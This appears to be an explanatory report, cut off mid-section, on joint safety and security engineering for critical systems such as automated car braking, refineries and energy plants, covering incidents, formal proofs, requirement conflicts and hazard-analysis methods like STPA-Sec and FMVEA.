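# Safety and security co-engineering for critical systems, and its extension to AI components

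## What are safety and security in a critical system, and what are formal methods?

Safety and security co-engineering is the practice of working out a system's safety requirements, which keep it from harming people, together with its security requirements, which keep attackers out, while the system is still in development. It applies to critical systems, whose failure can kill, injure or do grave damage, such as train signalling, a car's brakes or a refinery's emergency shutdown equipment. For decades, one group of engineers dealt with accidents in such systems and another with attacks. Co-engineering is an attempt to join their work. Part of it relies on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a design has a stated property.

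### The basic terms

A car with automated braking can illustrate the vocabulary. Radar and a camera measure the distance to whatever is ahead. A small computer uses the distance and speed to determine whether a collision is coming, and applies the brakes if the driver does not react.

*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm that the system causes to people or surroundings. Safety engineers reason along a chain from fault to hazard to accident. A *fault* is something wrong inside the system. In a car with automatic braking, it could be a corroded radar connector or a programming mistake that makes the computer lose readings. A fault may have no effect for years, but it can put the car into a *hazard*, a state that can lead to an accident, such as travelling at speed with the automatic brake out of action. Full braking on a clear motorway is also a hazard, because traffic behind may hit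 the car. The *accident* is the collision itself. Engineers distinguish hazards from accidents because they can design against hazards, but whether a hazard leads to an accident also depends on things they can't control, such as whether a lorry is standing round the next bend.

*Security* is the protection of the system and its data against deliberate attack. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can use, such as a car radio that accepts commands from anyone who reaches it over the telephone network. A *threat* is the prospect that a person or group with the means and a motive will use a vulnerability in a particular way. An attack may well lead to a hazard that the safety engineer has already listed. For example, an intruder who disables a car's brakes creates the same hazard as a failed brake computer.

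People who work on AI use the word "safety" more broadly, as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), a paper that brings the experience of critical-systems engineering to AI developers, notes this usage but keeps to the classical sense, in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment.

### Why two professions grew up apart

McDermid's *AI Safety and Security* (2025) dates safety engineering to the 1950s and cyber security to the 1960s, when it mainly concerned communications. He writes that engineers have long known that attackers can affect safety by exploiting a vulnerability, but that the two disciplines remain poorly integrated.

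Part of the reason is that they calculate differently. Suppose a radar fails on average once in 10,000 hours of driving, and the manufacturer fits two of them, either of which can trigger the brakes. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in a given hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. But suppose both radars run the same software, and an attacker finds a message that crashes it and sends it to both. If one radar fails, the other almost certainly fails too, so multiplying the two failure rates no longer gives the chance of losing both. The manufacturer also can't use records of past breakdowns to work out how often someone will decide to send that message.

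Design errors are awkward for safety engineers even without an attacker, because they are not random. The same input in the same circumstances triggers a programming mistake every time. Safety engineers deal with such mistakes through reviews, tests and strict development rules, and they can be somewhat less concerned if the triggering input is rare on real roads. An attacker, however, searches for that input. Unlike physical wear, attackers also adapt to the defences engineers add, for example by trying a window when a door has a new lock.

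The safety and security professions each developed their own training and vocabulary. Speakers at a safety symposium covered by EEJournal (2017) were aware of a gulf between the two groups, including in the words they used. Paul (2016), in *Project Deliverable D3.4.4*, a survey for an industrial research project, describes safety and security as two risk-driven activities that companies tackle separately. The survey lists security standards separately from safety standards, which cover cars, aircraft, spacecraft, railways, medical devices, nuclear plants and process plants.

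This division caused few problems when equipment wasn't networked, because someone who wanted to tamper with a car's brakes needed physical access to the car. Network connections removed that requirement. Troubitsyna (2019) explains in *Safety-security co-engineering (a formal outlook)* that control systems have become more open and interconnected, which gives them richer functions but also lets an attacker undermine safety by falsifying sensor data or hijacking the controls. According to ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses*, critical infrastructure often runs on old technology that was never designed to be connected to the internet.

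### Three incidents

In January 2014 an outside tester found a way into the radios of Fiat Chrysler cars. A communications port had been left open by mistake and accepted commands from unauthenticated sources, according to a chronology the company's American arm later gave the regulator (FCA US, 2015). The supplier immediately began work on a fix, which was built into 2015 model-year cars from July 2014. The company did not release the updated software for older cars until 16 July 2015. Five days later, WIRED reported that the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had taken remote control of a Jeep Cherokee. The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) reports that at lower speeds they could kill the engine, brake abruptly, disable the brakes, and turn the steering wheel while the car was in reverse. Two days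 after the WIRED article, the company recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

The case is instructive because the company argued that it had no defect to report. FCA US had recorded no complaints, warranty claims, or known accidents or injuries in vehicles that had been on the road for up to three years, and its committee concluded that the vulnerability was not a legal defect. That record would be respectable evidence for a part that wears out, but it is close to worthless for a part that an opponent can attack, because the count stays at zero until somebody chooses to act. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, still asked for a safety recall, and its head said that the step set "an important precedent" (PropertyCasualty360, 2015).

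Owners' complaints were no better as a measure, because most of them followed the publicity. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), the closing report of its inquiry, covers 30 complaints from owners who suspected hacking or something like it, 26 of them filed after the magazine article. None involved the braking and steering effects that the researchers had demonstrated, and NHTSA could not confirm hacking in any of them. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that the repair reached nearly all the recalled vehicles, with 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 remedied. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) cites the Jeep hack as evidence that a system may need to be secure in order to be safe.

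The Triton attack of 2017 targeted safety equipment directly. Besides its ordinary controls, a large chemical plant has a safety instrumented system, a set of separate controllers that halt the process when conditions become dangerous. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) places the attack at a Saudi petrochemical refinery. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the intruders moved from the office network through the control network to the safety controllers, where they installed malware that altered the controllers' software in memory. US prosecutors allege that the intruders meant the safety system to operate unsafely while appearing to work normally, according to the Department of Justice's summary of the indictment, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*.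 An ordinary malfunction elsewhere in the plant could then have become a catastrophe.

It did not come to that, because the malware had bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly and shut the plant down, in June and again in August. The owners blamed the June outage on a mechanical glitch and called in investigators only after the August one, according to a press article that InfoSec News circulated. The FBI reports that after the August shutdown the intruders broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded. The plant escaped partly because it was soundly designed, with controllers that stop the process when they detect an anomaly, and partly because the attackers programmed poorly. Engineers cannot count on the latter.

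The best-documented recent case comes from Poland. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and cold weather, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson, though neither electricity production nor the heat supply stopped. The team needed more than three months to reconstruct another attack from the same day, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) recounts that the attackers shut down this plant's steam turbine and water treatment system, and that only the operators' quick response kept the outage short and the heat supply running. The attackers got in through a private mobile network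 that was configured to let any device on it communicate with any other.

Staff at the smaller plant mistook the attack for a fault, as the refinery's owners had in 2017. Maintenance was under way that day, so they assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, according to Help Net Security's *Previously unseen entry vector used to breach Polish energy plant* (2026). They followed good practice for a fault by resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the control programs from backups. This shortened the outage but erased the logs that investigators would have needed.

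Attacks with physical effects remain rare. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites a count by the security vendor Waterfall Security Solutions of 57 worldwide in 2025. Such counts include only attacks that somebody recognised as attacks, and the people on site at both the refinery and the Polish plant at first did not realise they were under attack.

### What a formal method does

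To use a formal method, an engineer writes a mathematical model of the system, states a property the model should have, and then either proves the property or has a computer check every possible case. The result covers every situation the model allows, whereas testing, which is how engineers usually gain confidence in a design, covers only the situations somebody thought to try.

In the braking car example, let *d* be the gap to a stationary obstacle, *v* the speed of the car, and *b* the constant rate at which the brakes slow it. The model consists of these quantities and the rules by which they change. The property is that the car stops before it hits the obstacle, so *d* never falls below zero. The car needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which suggests that the computer should start braking while *d* is still at least v²/(2b).

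The proof that the rule works uses the quantity 2*bd* − *v*². While the car brakes, *d* shrinks at the rate *v* and *v* shrinks at the rate *b*, so the quantity changes at the rate −2*bv* + 2*vb*, which is zero, and it keeps the value it had when braking began. The rule ensured that this value was not negative, so 2*bd* is at least *v*² until the car stops. Since *v*² cannot be negative, neither can *d*. The condition 2*bd* ≥ *v*² is an *invariant*, meaning that it holds in every state the system can reach. The proof is short and covers every speed and gap.

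A real computer checks the road at intervals, so the rule needs a margin for the distance the car travels between checks. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is 25 metres. Checking every tenth of a second adds 2 metres, so the computer must brake at 27 metres.

Exhaustive checking suits designs with a finite number of states. Suppose the brake controller has three modes (off, watching, braking), a sensor that works or has failed, and a pedal that the driver presses or does not. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. A program called a model checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible step, and looks for a reachable state that violates the property, such as one in which the controller is braking based on a failed sensor's reading. If it finds one, it gives the engineer the sequence of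 steps that leads there. Large designs are hard to check this way because every additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, and thirty such variables make more than a billion.

Either way, the result applies to the model and its assumptions. On a wet road the brakes may slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second. The computer still brakes at 27 metres, but the car now needs 50, so it hits the obstacle at about 49 km/h. The proof is still correct, because it assumed better grip. The car can also crash despite a correct proof if the programmer mistypes the rule, so that the software differs from the model, or if an attacker feeds the computer a gap of 60 metres when the true one is 27. A safety proof that leaves out the attacker assumes, usually without saying so, that nobody has falsified the sensor readings.

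One remedy is to include the attacker in the model. If the engineer lets the reported gap take any value, the braking proof fails. The point at which it fails shows that either the link from the radar to the computer needs protection or the computer needs an independent second measurement. Troubitsyna describes work of this kind, which specifies and verifies how a system behaves under both accidental and malicious faults. Engineers can write such models in Event-B, for example, which models a system as a set of guarded events.

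### Learned components

All of this assumes that someone can write down what each part of the system is supposed to do. A *learned component* is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, which is a long series of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. Training adjusts the numbers in the network, often millions of them, until its outputs match a large set of examples. The part of a braking system that detects pedestrians in camera images is typically a learned component. No engineer wrote a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so there is no rule to check the network against.

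Green's *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?* gives a hypothetical example in which a speck of dust on a camera lens leads a car's neural network to read a 30 mph sign as 70, and the car accelerates. "Fault" is a poor word for this, because the network did its arithmetic correctly and no line of its program is wrong. If a person can cause the same misreading on purpose, for example with a sticker on the sign, the weakness is also a vulnerability. Researchers can prove some properties of trained networks, but they must first state the property to be proved. If the braking car gets the gap *d* from a camera and a network, the property would have to be that the network's estimate never exceeds the true gap by more than some margin, on any road and in any weather. Nobody knows how to write "any road and any weather" as a condition on the pixels of an image.

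## How do safety and security requirements help or hinder each other?

When the same equipment has separate lists of safety and security requirements, somebody has to work out how the requirements affect one another. *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) sorts these relationships into conditional dependency, mutual reinforcement, antagonism and independence. Kriaa's doctoral thesis on the same subject (2016) credits the scheme to earlier work by Pietre-Cambacedes and gives industrial examples.

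### The four interactions

In a *conditional dependency*, one requirement can hold only if another does. Railway signalling, for example, uses sensors that report train positions to keep trains apart. An intruder who can alter those reports may cause the signalling to send a train onto an occupied stretch of track, even though every component works as designed, so the safety requirement depends on the security requirement. Security can also depend on safety. In the crisis after an accident, safety functions may take priority on the operators' screens and displace security alarms, so that an intruder goes unnoticed.

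*Mutual reinforcement* means that meeting one requirement helps to meet the other. Kriaa gives the example of messages between controllers. To catch transmission errors, the sender usually attaches a cyclic redundancy check, a short number calculated from the message by a published formula. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the numbers differ. This detects errors caused by electrical noise but not tampering, because an attacker can change the message and recalculate the number. A message authentication code is a similar number calculated with a secret key, so only someone who holds the key can produce it. The receiver's check of this code also fails if noise has changed the message, so the code can replace the redundancy check and detect both errors and tampering.

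Replacing a redundancy check with an authentication code has drawbacks. A redundancy check is certain to catch some patterns of error, such as short bursts, whereas an authentication code catches any given error only with very high probability. A 32-bit authentication code misses about one corrupted message in four billion. Authentication codes also take longer to calculate, and if the sender and receiver hold different keys, the receiver discards intact messages.

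*Antagonism* is a conflict between requirements. The standard example is the exit door of a building with restricted access, which the fire engineer wants unlocked and the security engineer wants locked. Kriaa also retells a story about a European luxury car that thieves stole unusually often. Its designers wanted the doors to unlock if the car rolled over in an accident, and they detected a roll-over by the weight on the roof. Thieves found that they could unlock the car by jumping on the roof. In *Challenges for Interference Analysis of Quality Attributes during Systems Evolution*, Martinez, Godot and colleagues (2020) point out that a security method can also introduce a delay that a safety requirement forbids.

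*Independence* means that the requirements do not affect each other. A second, identical controller may protect a plant against breakdowns but not against an attacker, as with the second radar in the previous section. Kriaa considers such cases worth recording because people too easily assume that a safety assessment will also identify the security risks.

### Definitions in terms of events

These descriptions leave room to argue about which label fits a given case. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), a survey from the University of Twente, proposes stricter definitions. It replaces each requirement with the undesirable event that would break it. For example, "everyone can get out during a fire" becomes "someone is trapped during a fire".

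Event B is conditionally dependent on event A if B occurs whenever A does. For example, if altering a position report always makes the signalling act on a false position, preventing the second event requires preventing the first. Two events are antagonistic with respect to a third, C, if C causes one and the absence of C causes the other. In the door example, C is "the door is unlocked".

The survey defines reinforcement using the combinations of events that are just sufficient to cause an accident. Event A reinforces event B if every such combination that contains B also contains A, and the reinforcement is mutual if the reverse is also true. Two events are independent only if the probability of both occurring equals the product of their separate probabilities and neither reinforces the other.

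Reinforcement between safety and security can run in only one direction. Suppose an explosion at a refinery like the one in the Triton attack requires both a process malfunction and a failed shutdown controller, and the controller can fail through either tampering or a random breakdown. Tampering can then cause an explosion only in combination with a malfunction, so the malfunction reinforces tampering, and preventing malfunctions also makes tampering harmless. The reverse does not hold, because a malfunction can still combine with a random breakdown even without tampering. Kolb and colleagues accordingly suggest defining one-way reinforcement first and treating mutual reinforcement as a special case.

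A drawback of the stricter definition is that it excludes the authentication code. A message corrupted by noise and a message forged by an attacker can each cause a wrong command alone, so neither event needs the other. The code is useful because a single measure blocks both events, but the definition mentions only events and leaves out measures. Kolb and colleagues call for further work on the definitions, to cover the direction of an interaction, its strength and whether its effect is good or bad.

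### The locked door

The survey models the exit door in most of the formalisms it compares. Its version in Event-B uses variables that are either 0 or 1. Let *d* = 1 mean that the door is open, *f* = 1 that there is a fire, and *b* = 1 that there is a burglary. The two requirements are:

- Safety: if *f* = 1, then *d* = 1.
- Security: if *b* = 1, then *d* = 0.

Each is easy to satisfy alone. The table goes through the four possible situations.

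| Fire (*f*) | Burglary (*b*) | Safety requires | Security requires | Allowed values of *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | nothing | nothing | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 0 | *d* = 1 | nothing | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | nothing | *d* = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0 | none |

In the last row, the door would have to be open and closed at once. Both requirements can therefore hold in every state only if that row never occurs, that is, if "*f* = 0 or *b* = 0". Kolb and colleagues reach this condition as they add fire and then burglary to the model, and they say it is unrealistic to expect the two never to coincide.

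A burglar can deliberately create the situation in the fourth row by starting a fire, or merely by setting off the alarm if the alarm releases the lock. The survey mentions this trick as an example of how attackers exploit safety functions. The owner of the building therefore can't ignore the combination of fire and burglary as too rare to matter, which might be reasonable if the two were unrelated.

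A second model of the door, written in the modelling language Alloy, leads to a stricter condition. Its security requirement is that no door can ever be opened, from outside or inside, whether or not a burglar is present. If the building has any doors, the safety and security requirements then both hold only if there is never a fire. The door is the same in both models, so part of the difficulty must come from how the modeller describes it.

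One can go further and remove the contradiction altogether. Replace *d* with two variables: let *x* = 1 mean that a person inside can leave, and *e* = 1 that a person outside can enter. The requirements become:

- Safety: if *f* = 1, then *x* = 1.
- Security: if *b* = 1, then *e* = 0.

If a fire and a burglary happen at the same time, the requirements are *x* = 1 and *e* = 0, which do not contradict each other. A door that always has these values satisfies both requirements in all four situations, without having to detect fire or burglars. Many public buildings have such a door. It has no handle on the outside and a panic bar on the inside that releases the latch when pushed.

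The original model excluded this door because it used one variable for both directions, which assumes that *x* = *e*. Adding that equation to the new model brings the contradiction back. The equation holds for a simple bolt but not for a panic bar, so the proof of conflict doesn't apply to doors with panic bars. Some conflict remains even with a panic bar. A burglar can slip in while someone is coming out. Firefighters also need to enter during a fire, and requiring *e* = 1 whenever *f* = 1 would contradict the security requirement again, unless the model distinguishes a firefighter with a key from a burglar without one.

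### Settling a conflict in a car

Car makers analyse the same vehicle twice, with a hazard analysis and risk assessment under the safety standard ISO 26262 and a threat analysis and risk assessment under the security standard ISO 21434. *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2025), which uses automotive braking as its example, notes that teams often carry out the two assessments separately. According to the paper, the results may include security features that compromise safety, or requirements that no design can satisfy together.

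This might happen with the automatic brake from the previous section. Suppose the safety team requires the car to brake whenever the radar reports a real obstacle, and the security team requires the brake computer to ignore any report whose authentication code is wrong. With the radar as the only sensor, both requirements can hold only if a report of a real obstacle never carries a wrong code. That is the same kind of condition as "*f* = 0 or *b* = 0", and it fails when a garage fits a new radar without giving it the right key.

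The delay from checking the code is easier to deal with. If the check takes a hundredth of a second, a car at 20 metres per second travels another 20 centimetres, so the computer must start braking at 27.2 metres instead of 27. The engineers can widen the margin, as long as someone tells the safety team about the delay.

Redesign is usually the best remedy for the conflict over wrong codes, as it was for the door. The safety team wants the car to brake for real obstacles, and the security team wants forged reports to have no effect. An independent camera would let the computer tell real obstacles from forged reports in many cases, because the computer could brake on a doubtful radar report when the camera also shows an obstacle. The luxury car needed a similar change. A sensor that measured the tilt of the body instead of the weight on the roof would have distinguished a roll-over from a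 thief. However, redesign costs money, and a new sensor adds its own faults and vulnerabilities.

If redesign does not remove a conflict, engineers can give one requirement priority in each operating mode. While the car is moving, the computer might brake gently and warn the driver even if it cannot confirm the report. While the car is parked, it can refuse every message without a valid code, because waiting does no harm. However, an attacker who can falsify the signal that sets the mode could make a moving car register as parked, and the computer would then ignore a warning that it should have acted on. A lock that opens on a fire alarm has the same weakness. Priority by mode therefore turns an antagonism into a conditional dependency, because safety now relies on protecting the mode signal.

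Some risk will remain, for example on a foggy night when the radar's code is wrong and the camera can't see. To decide whether to accept it, the manufacturer needs a way to compare harms. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) works through a headlamp example from the standard, which rates each kind of damage for its effect on safety, finances, operation and privacy. Losing the headlamp unexpectedly while driving at night counts as major for safety, and being unable to switch it on counts as moderate. An attacker could cause the first by forging a message on the car's internal network, and the second by flooding it with traffic.

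Authentication codes protect against forged messages, but they also add data to the network, which could worsen the delay caused by the second attack. Dantas and colleagues propose writing security arguments in logic so that engineers can query them automatically. One of their sample queries checks whether a new countermeasure breaks a safety assumption, for instance by increasing latency.

Ranking accidental and malicious risks together can support the decision to accept a risk. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism*, a study of a pipeline and its control system, ranks the risks that lead to a safety problem, whether they begin with an accident or an attack. It first uses a simple case to show how such a model can guide a decision when safety and security requirements conflict. The quality of the ranking depends on its inputs, and Kriaa warns that attacks are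 harder to quantify than failures.

Both the safety and security teams need to check whichever remedy the engineers choose, since a fix for safety can undermine security, and vice versa. Ponsard, Massonet and Dallons describe a process for a connected car with automated braking in which system, safety and security engineers work on the same model. The engineers review proposed resolutions in a second round, and all the analysts also take part in regular validation reviews. *SaSeVAL* (2021) describes a cross-check in which safety experts compare the hazardous events from the safety assessment with the damage scenarios from the security assessment.

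Such reviews are most useful early, while the design is still easy to change. Yet *Secure by design through integrated security, safety and human factors* (2026), which covers critical infrastructure and defence, reports that projects often decide on authentication and safety interlocks in parallel during early planning, when it is hard to see how those decisions interact.

### What the modelling languages lack

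A modelling language could help by including a symbol for a conflict between two requirements, which software could then find and report. Kolb and colleagues examined 14 formalisms for analysing safety and security together, and none introduces a construct specifically for interactions between the two. Half combine fault trees, which break an unwanted event down into component failures, with attack trees, which break one down into attack steps. All 14 draw on existing safety and security methods.

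Five of the 14 can express all four interactions, but only with general-purpose constructs. Trees usually express antagonism with a NOT gate, which outputs the opposite of its input. For example, the event "the door is unlocked" feeds the burglary branch directly and the fire branch through a NOT gate. Attack-fault trees, one of the five, have no NOT gate. The modeller instead links two opposite events so that the probability of one drops to zero when the other is active, which the survey describes as somewhat artificial.

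Ordinary logic was enough to expose the conflict over the door, so a special construct may not be necessary. The survey leaves that open, partly because most of the published case studies are small. A practical drawback of a NOT gate is that the analyst has to know about the conflict before drawing it. Event-B and Alloy can reveal a conflict that nobody suspected, through a condition that cannot hold or a check that fails. But a failed check looks much the same whether safety and security conflict or the modeller made a mistake, so someone still has to work out the cause.

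Later work has made some progress on the concepts. Arnaboldi and colleagues, including Kolb, use a minimal logic for computer-controlled physical systems to classify several kinds of interaction between requirements, taking into account whether the requirements still hold after the system changes. Their classes generalise feature interaction, in which two functions interfere with each other. They suggest that engineers can use the ideas when revising a design without writing a formal model. The classification appears in a workshop paper and is not yet an established notation with supporting tools. An undated call for a doctoral project from INSTN, a French institute for nuclear science and technology, still says that system models do not always capture the links between safety and security, and that the risk analyses are manual, slow and prone to error.

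## How can hazards and attacks be found in one analysis?

Engineers must find safety and security requirements before they can reconcile them. Most methods for finding both together began as ways to look for hazards, and researchers later added questions about attackers. The methods differ mainly in whether the search starts from the commands that control the system, from its parts, from the ways people use it, or from its goals.

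### STPA, worked for the command "brake"

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that control a system. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens because nothing kept the system's behaviour within safe limits, and a broken part is only one possible reason.

The analysis has four steps. The analyst begins by listing the losses to prevent, which can include anything that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. For the car with automated braking, the list might contain death or injury, damage to the car, and a leak of the driver's recorded journeys. Next come the hazards, which the analyst describes for the car as a whole, assuming the worst surroundings:

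- H1: the car is too close to an obstacle to stop in time.
- H2: the car slows sharply on a clear road.
- H3: an outsider can read the record of journeys.

"Brake failure" does not belong on this list. It is a possible cause of H1, and an analyst who names causes this early may overlook others.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls what and what information comes back. The driver can press the pedal or switch off the automatic brake. The computer sends the "brake" command to the brakes and receives readings from the radar, the camera and the wheel-speed sensors. From these readings it maintains a *process model*, a set of values, which may be wrong, for the gap, the speed and whether the car has stopped.

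In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe: the computer does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for the wrong length of time. The analyst then turns each unsafe case into a constraint, which requires the computer to avoid that case.

| "Brake" is unsafe when | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
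| not given | The computer does not command braking when an obstacle is within stopping distance and the driver has not reacted (H1) | It must command braking in that situation |
| given wrongly | It commands full braking on a clear road with traffic close behind (H2) | It must not command full braking on a clear road |
| given at the wrong time | It commands braking only after the gap has fallen below the stopping distance (H1) | It must command braking while the gap is still long enough |
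| given for the wrong duration | It releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards the obstacle (H1) | It must keep braking until the car has stopped or the way is clear |

The last two rows matter as much as the others. When the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the computer should brake 27 metres from the obstacle. If it brakes half a second late, only 17 metres remain and the car hits the obstacle at about 41 km/h. If it brakes on time but releases the brakes after two seconds, the car is still moving at 14 km/h with no more than three metres left.

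Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances in each row and may miss some. The analyst must also keep a row even when a safeguard exists, such as the driver's own pedal, because STPA is a worst-case analysis and the safeguard may not work.

The fourth step looks for causes. The computer might fail to command braking because it has lost power, its program is wrong, or its process model is wrong. The *STPA Handbook* gives an example of a wrong process model in an aircraft's automatic brake. Wheel-speed signals can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working, so the brake computer registers the aircraft as stopped. A car whose wheels lock on ice could have the same problem. No part has failed, because the sensor correctly reports that the wheel isn't turning. The analyst adds a constraint that the computer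 must not treat zero wheel speed alone as proof that the car has stopped. The analyst also looks for reasons why the brakes might not carry out a correct command, such as a hydraulic leak.

Writing the scenarios is the hardest step to do thoroughly, because causes don't fit into a four-row table. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal way to write them, meant to help newcomers who get stuck and to give reviewers a way to find gaps.

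### Adding the attacker

STPA for Security (STPA-Sec) keeps the steps of STPA. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed it to shift analysts' attention from threats to the vulnerable states that threats exploit. When looking for causes, the analyst also asks whether an adversary could produce each flaw. Later researchers added prompts, which Torkildson and colleagues list as tampered feedback, a manipulated control algorithm and deliberate congestion of the feedback path.

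In the braking car, tampered feedback could be a falsified reading of the gap. A manipulated algorithm could be brake software that an intruder has replaced. Congestion could be a flood of messages that delays the radar readings. All of these lead to unsafe control actions already in the table, so the safety and security engineers can work from one list.

Some constraints also serve both safety and security. The one about zero wheel speed protects the car on ice and against a forged wheel-speed message. Engineers still have to consider the attacker when choosing how to meet it. Comparing the wheel speed with the radar reading is enough on ice, but an intruder who can forge one message may be able to forge both.

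A control structure is abstract, so it can hide a route for an attacker. For example, the arrow from the radar to the computer looks the same whether the two are connected by a dedicated cable or share a network with the car radio. STPA-SafeSec, which Friedberg and colleagues published in 2017, combines STPA and STPA-Sec and maps the abstract diagram to the real components. An analyst who did this for the Jeep would therefore have had to include the radio.

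Once the constraints are written down, engineers can check them for the conflicts described in the previous section. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a method by Pereira and colleagues that combines STPA with NIST SP 800-30, a US government guide on security risk, and automatically checks pairs of constraints for conflicts. With other methods, such as SHARCS, engineers can then prove that a design satisfies the constraints.

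Researchers have adopted the STPA family fairly widely. *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems* (2020), a literature survey, found it in seven studies, making it the most common group of techniques after formal methods.

### Rating threats and listing parts

Car makers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) under ISO 26262. Engineers combine possible malfunctions with driving situations, such as parking or motorway driving. According to itemis' *HARA (Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment)*, they rate each resulting hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control the outcome. The ratings determine an integrity level, which sets how strictly the manufacturer must develop the function.

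*SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) combines this analysis with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the radar link, an engineer would list a forged reading under spoofing and a flooded network under denial of service.

The engineer then rates each threat by the resources and knowledge an attacker needs and by how serious the outcome would be. The rating determines how many countermeasures the design needs. A threat that could injure someone also goes into the hazard analysis. The forged reading, for example, becomes a cause of unintended braking on a motorway, and the safety team rates that hazard in the usual way. However, the rating for how often a driving situation arises fits attacks badly, because an attacker can wait for the most dangerous situation.

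SAHARA's checklist has an entry for stolen information, which helps with H3. But a checklist suits known kinds of threat and directs attention to one link or part at a time. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) describes SAHARA as structured brainstorming, so the result depends on who takes part.

Current automotive threat analysis partly combines safety and security. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) applies it to an attack that enters through Bluetooth and passes along a chain of control units. The analyst identifies the damage, the threats that could cause it and the paths an attacker could take. Each attack is then rated for feasibility and impact, and the two ratings are combined into a risk. Safety impact is rated by the criteria of ISO 26262, so the safety and security teams at least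 measure injuries on the same scale. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) proposes going further for cars that perceive the road with neural networks, by using one system description and deriving safety and security goals together.

Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA) starts from a list of parts. The older method that it extends gives each part a row for every way it can fail. FMVEA adds rows for the ways someone can attack the part, and these threat modes also name the vulnerability and the likely attacker. For the radar, two of the rows might look like this:

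| Mode | Cause | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Failure: the radar sends no readings | Corroded connector | The automatic brake does not work |
| Threat: the computer receives forged readings | An intruder on the car's network, whose messages carry no authentication code | The car brakes on a clear road, or does not brake for an obstacle |

A manufacturer can easily divide this work among teams, each responsible for its own parts. But the locked wheels on ice would not appear in any row, because no part has failed and nobody has attacked one. Yu, Wagner and Luo point out in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2021) that attacks can also succeed through the interaction of components that are each secure.

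### Starting from uses or goals

CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems) starts from the ways people use the system. The analyst draws ordinary use cases and then *misuse cases*, in which someone causes harm by accident or on purpose. For the car, a use case might be "the garage updates the brake software", with misuse cases in which a mechanic installs the version for a different model or a thief poses as the garage. The analyst then draws a sequence diagram that shows the messages in order and the point where the car should have checked the sender and the version.

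Wei and Madnick compared CHASSIS with STPA-Sec on over-the-air software updates for cars. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) reports that STPA-Sec was stronger on the people and organisations around the car, while CHASSIS gave more coverage to information flows and what an attacker might do. Yu and colleagues add that STPA-Sec is easier to apply to an early concept, because CHASSIS requires use cases and sequence diagrams, which usually don't exist until technical development is under way.

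Goal-oriented elicitation starts from the system's goals, such as a car stopping before it reaches anything in its path. An *obstacle* is anything that would defeat this goal, such as mud on the radar. An *anti-goal* is an outcome that a malicious agent wants, such as a sudden stop on a motorway. No one intends an obstacle, so the analyst only needs to ask what could cause it. For an anti-goal, the analyst asks how the agent would achieve it and breaks the answer down into steps.

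In their shared model of a connected car, Ponsard and colleagues tag each entry SAFE or SEC, depending on which analysis identified it. They can then look for a remedy that addresses both kinds of entry, which may cost less than separate remedies. As with misuse cases, the analyst has to imagine what the attacker wants.

### The boat study

The boat study by Torkildson and colleagues, from the research institute SINTEF, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and elsewhere, is one of the few attempts to compare these methods by counting what each one finds. They analysed Revolt, a three-metre, 257-kilogram model of a planned ship, built at one-twentieth scale. The model was still under development and not yet fully autonomous.

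The team had already analysed the boat in 2018, using STPA and then STPA-Sec. Their list of losses ranged from collision and sinking to loss of information. They examined the commands that set the boat's position, speed and course, and the control of access to its systems. They found that a speed command from the shore could arrive too late if somebody jammed the Wi-Fi link.

For the new study, they tried five ways of modelling threats alongside STPA-Sec and counted the threats that each one added.

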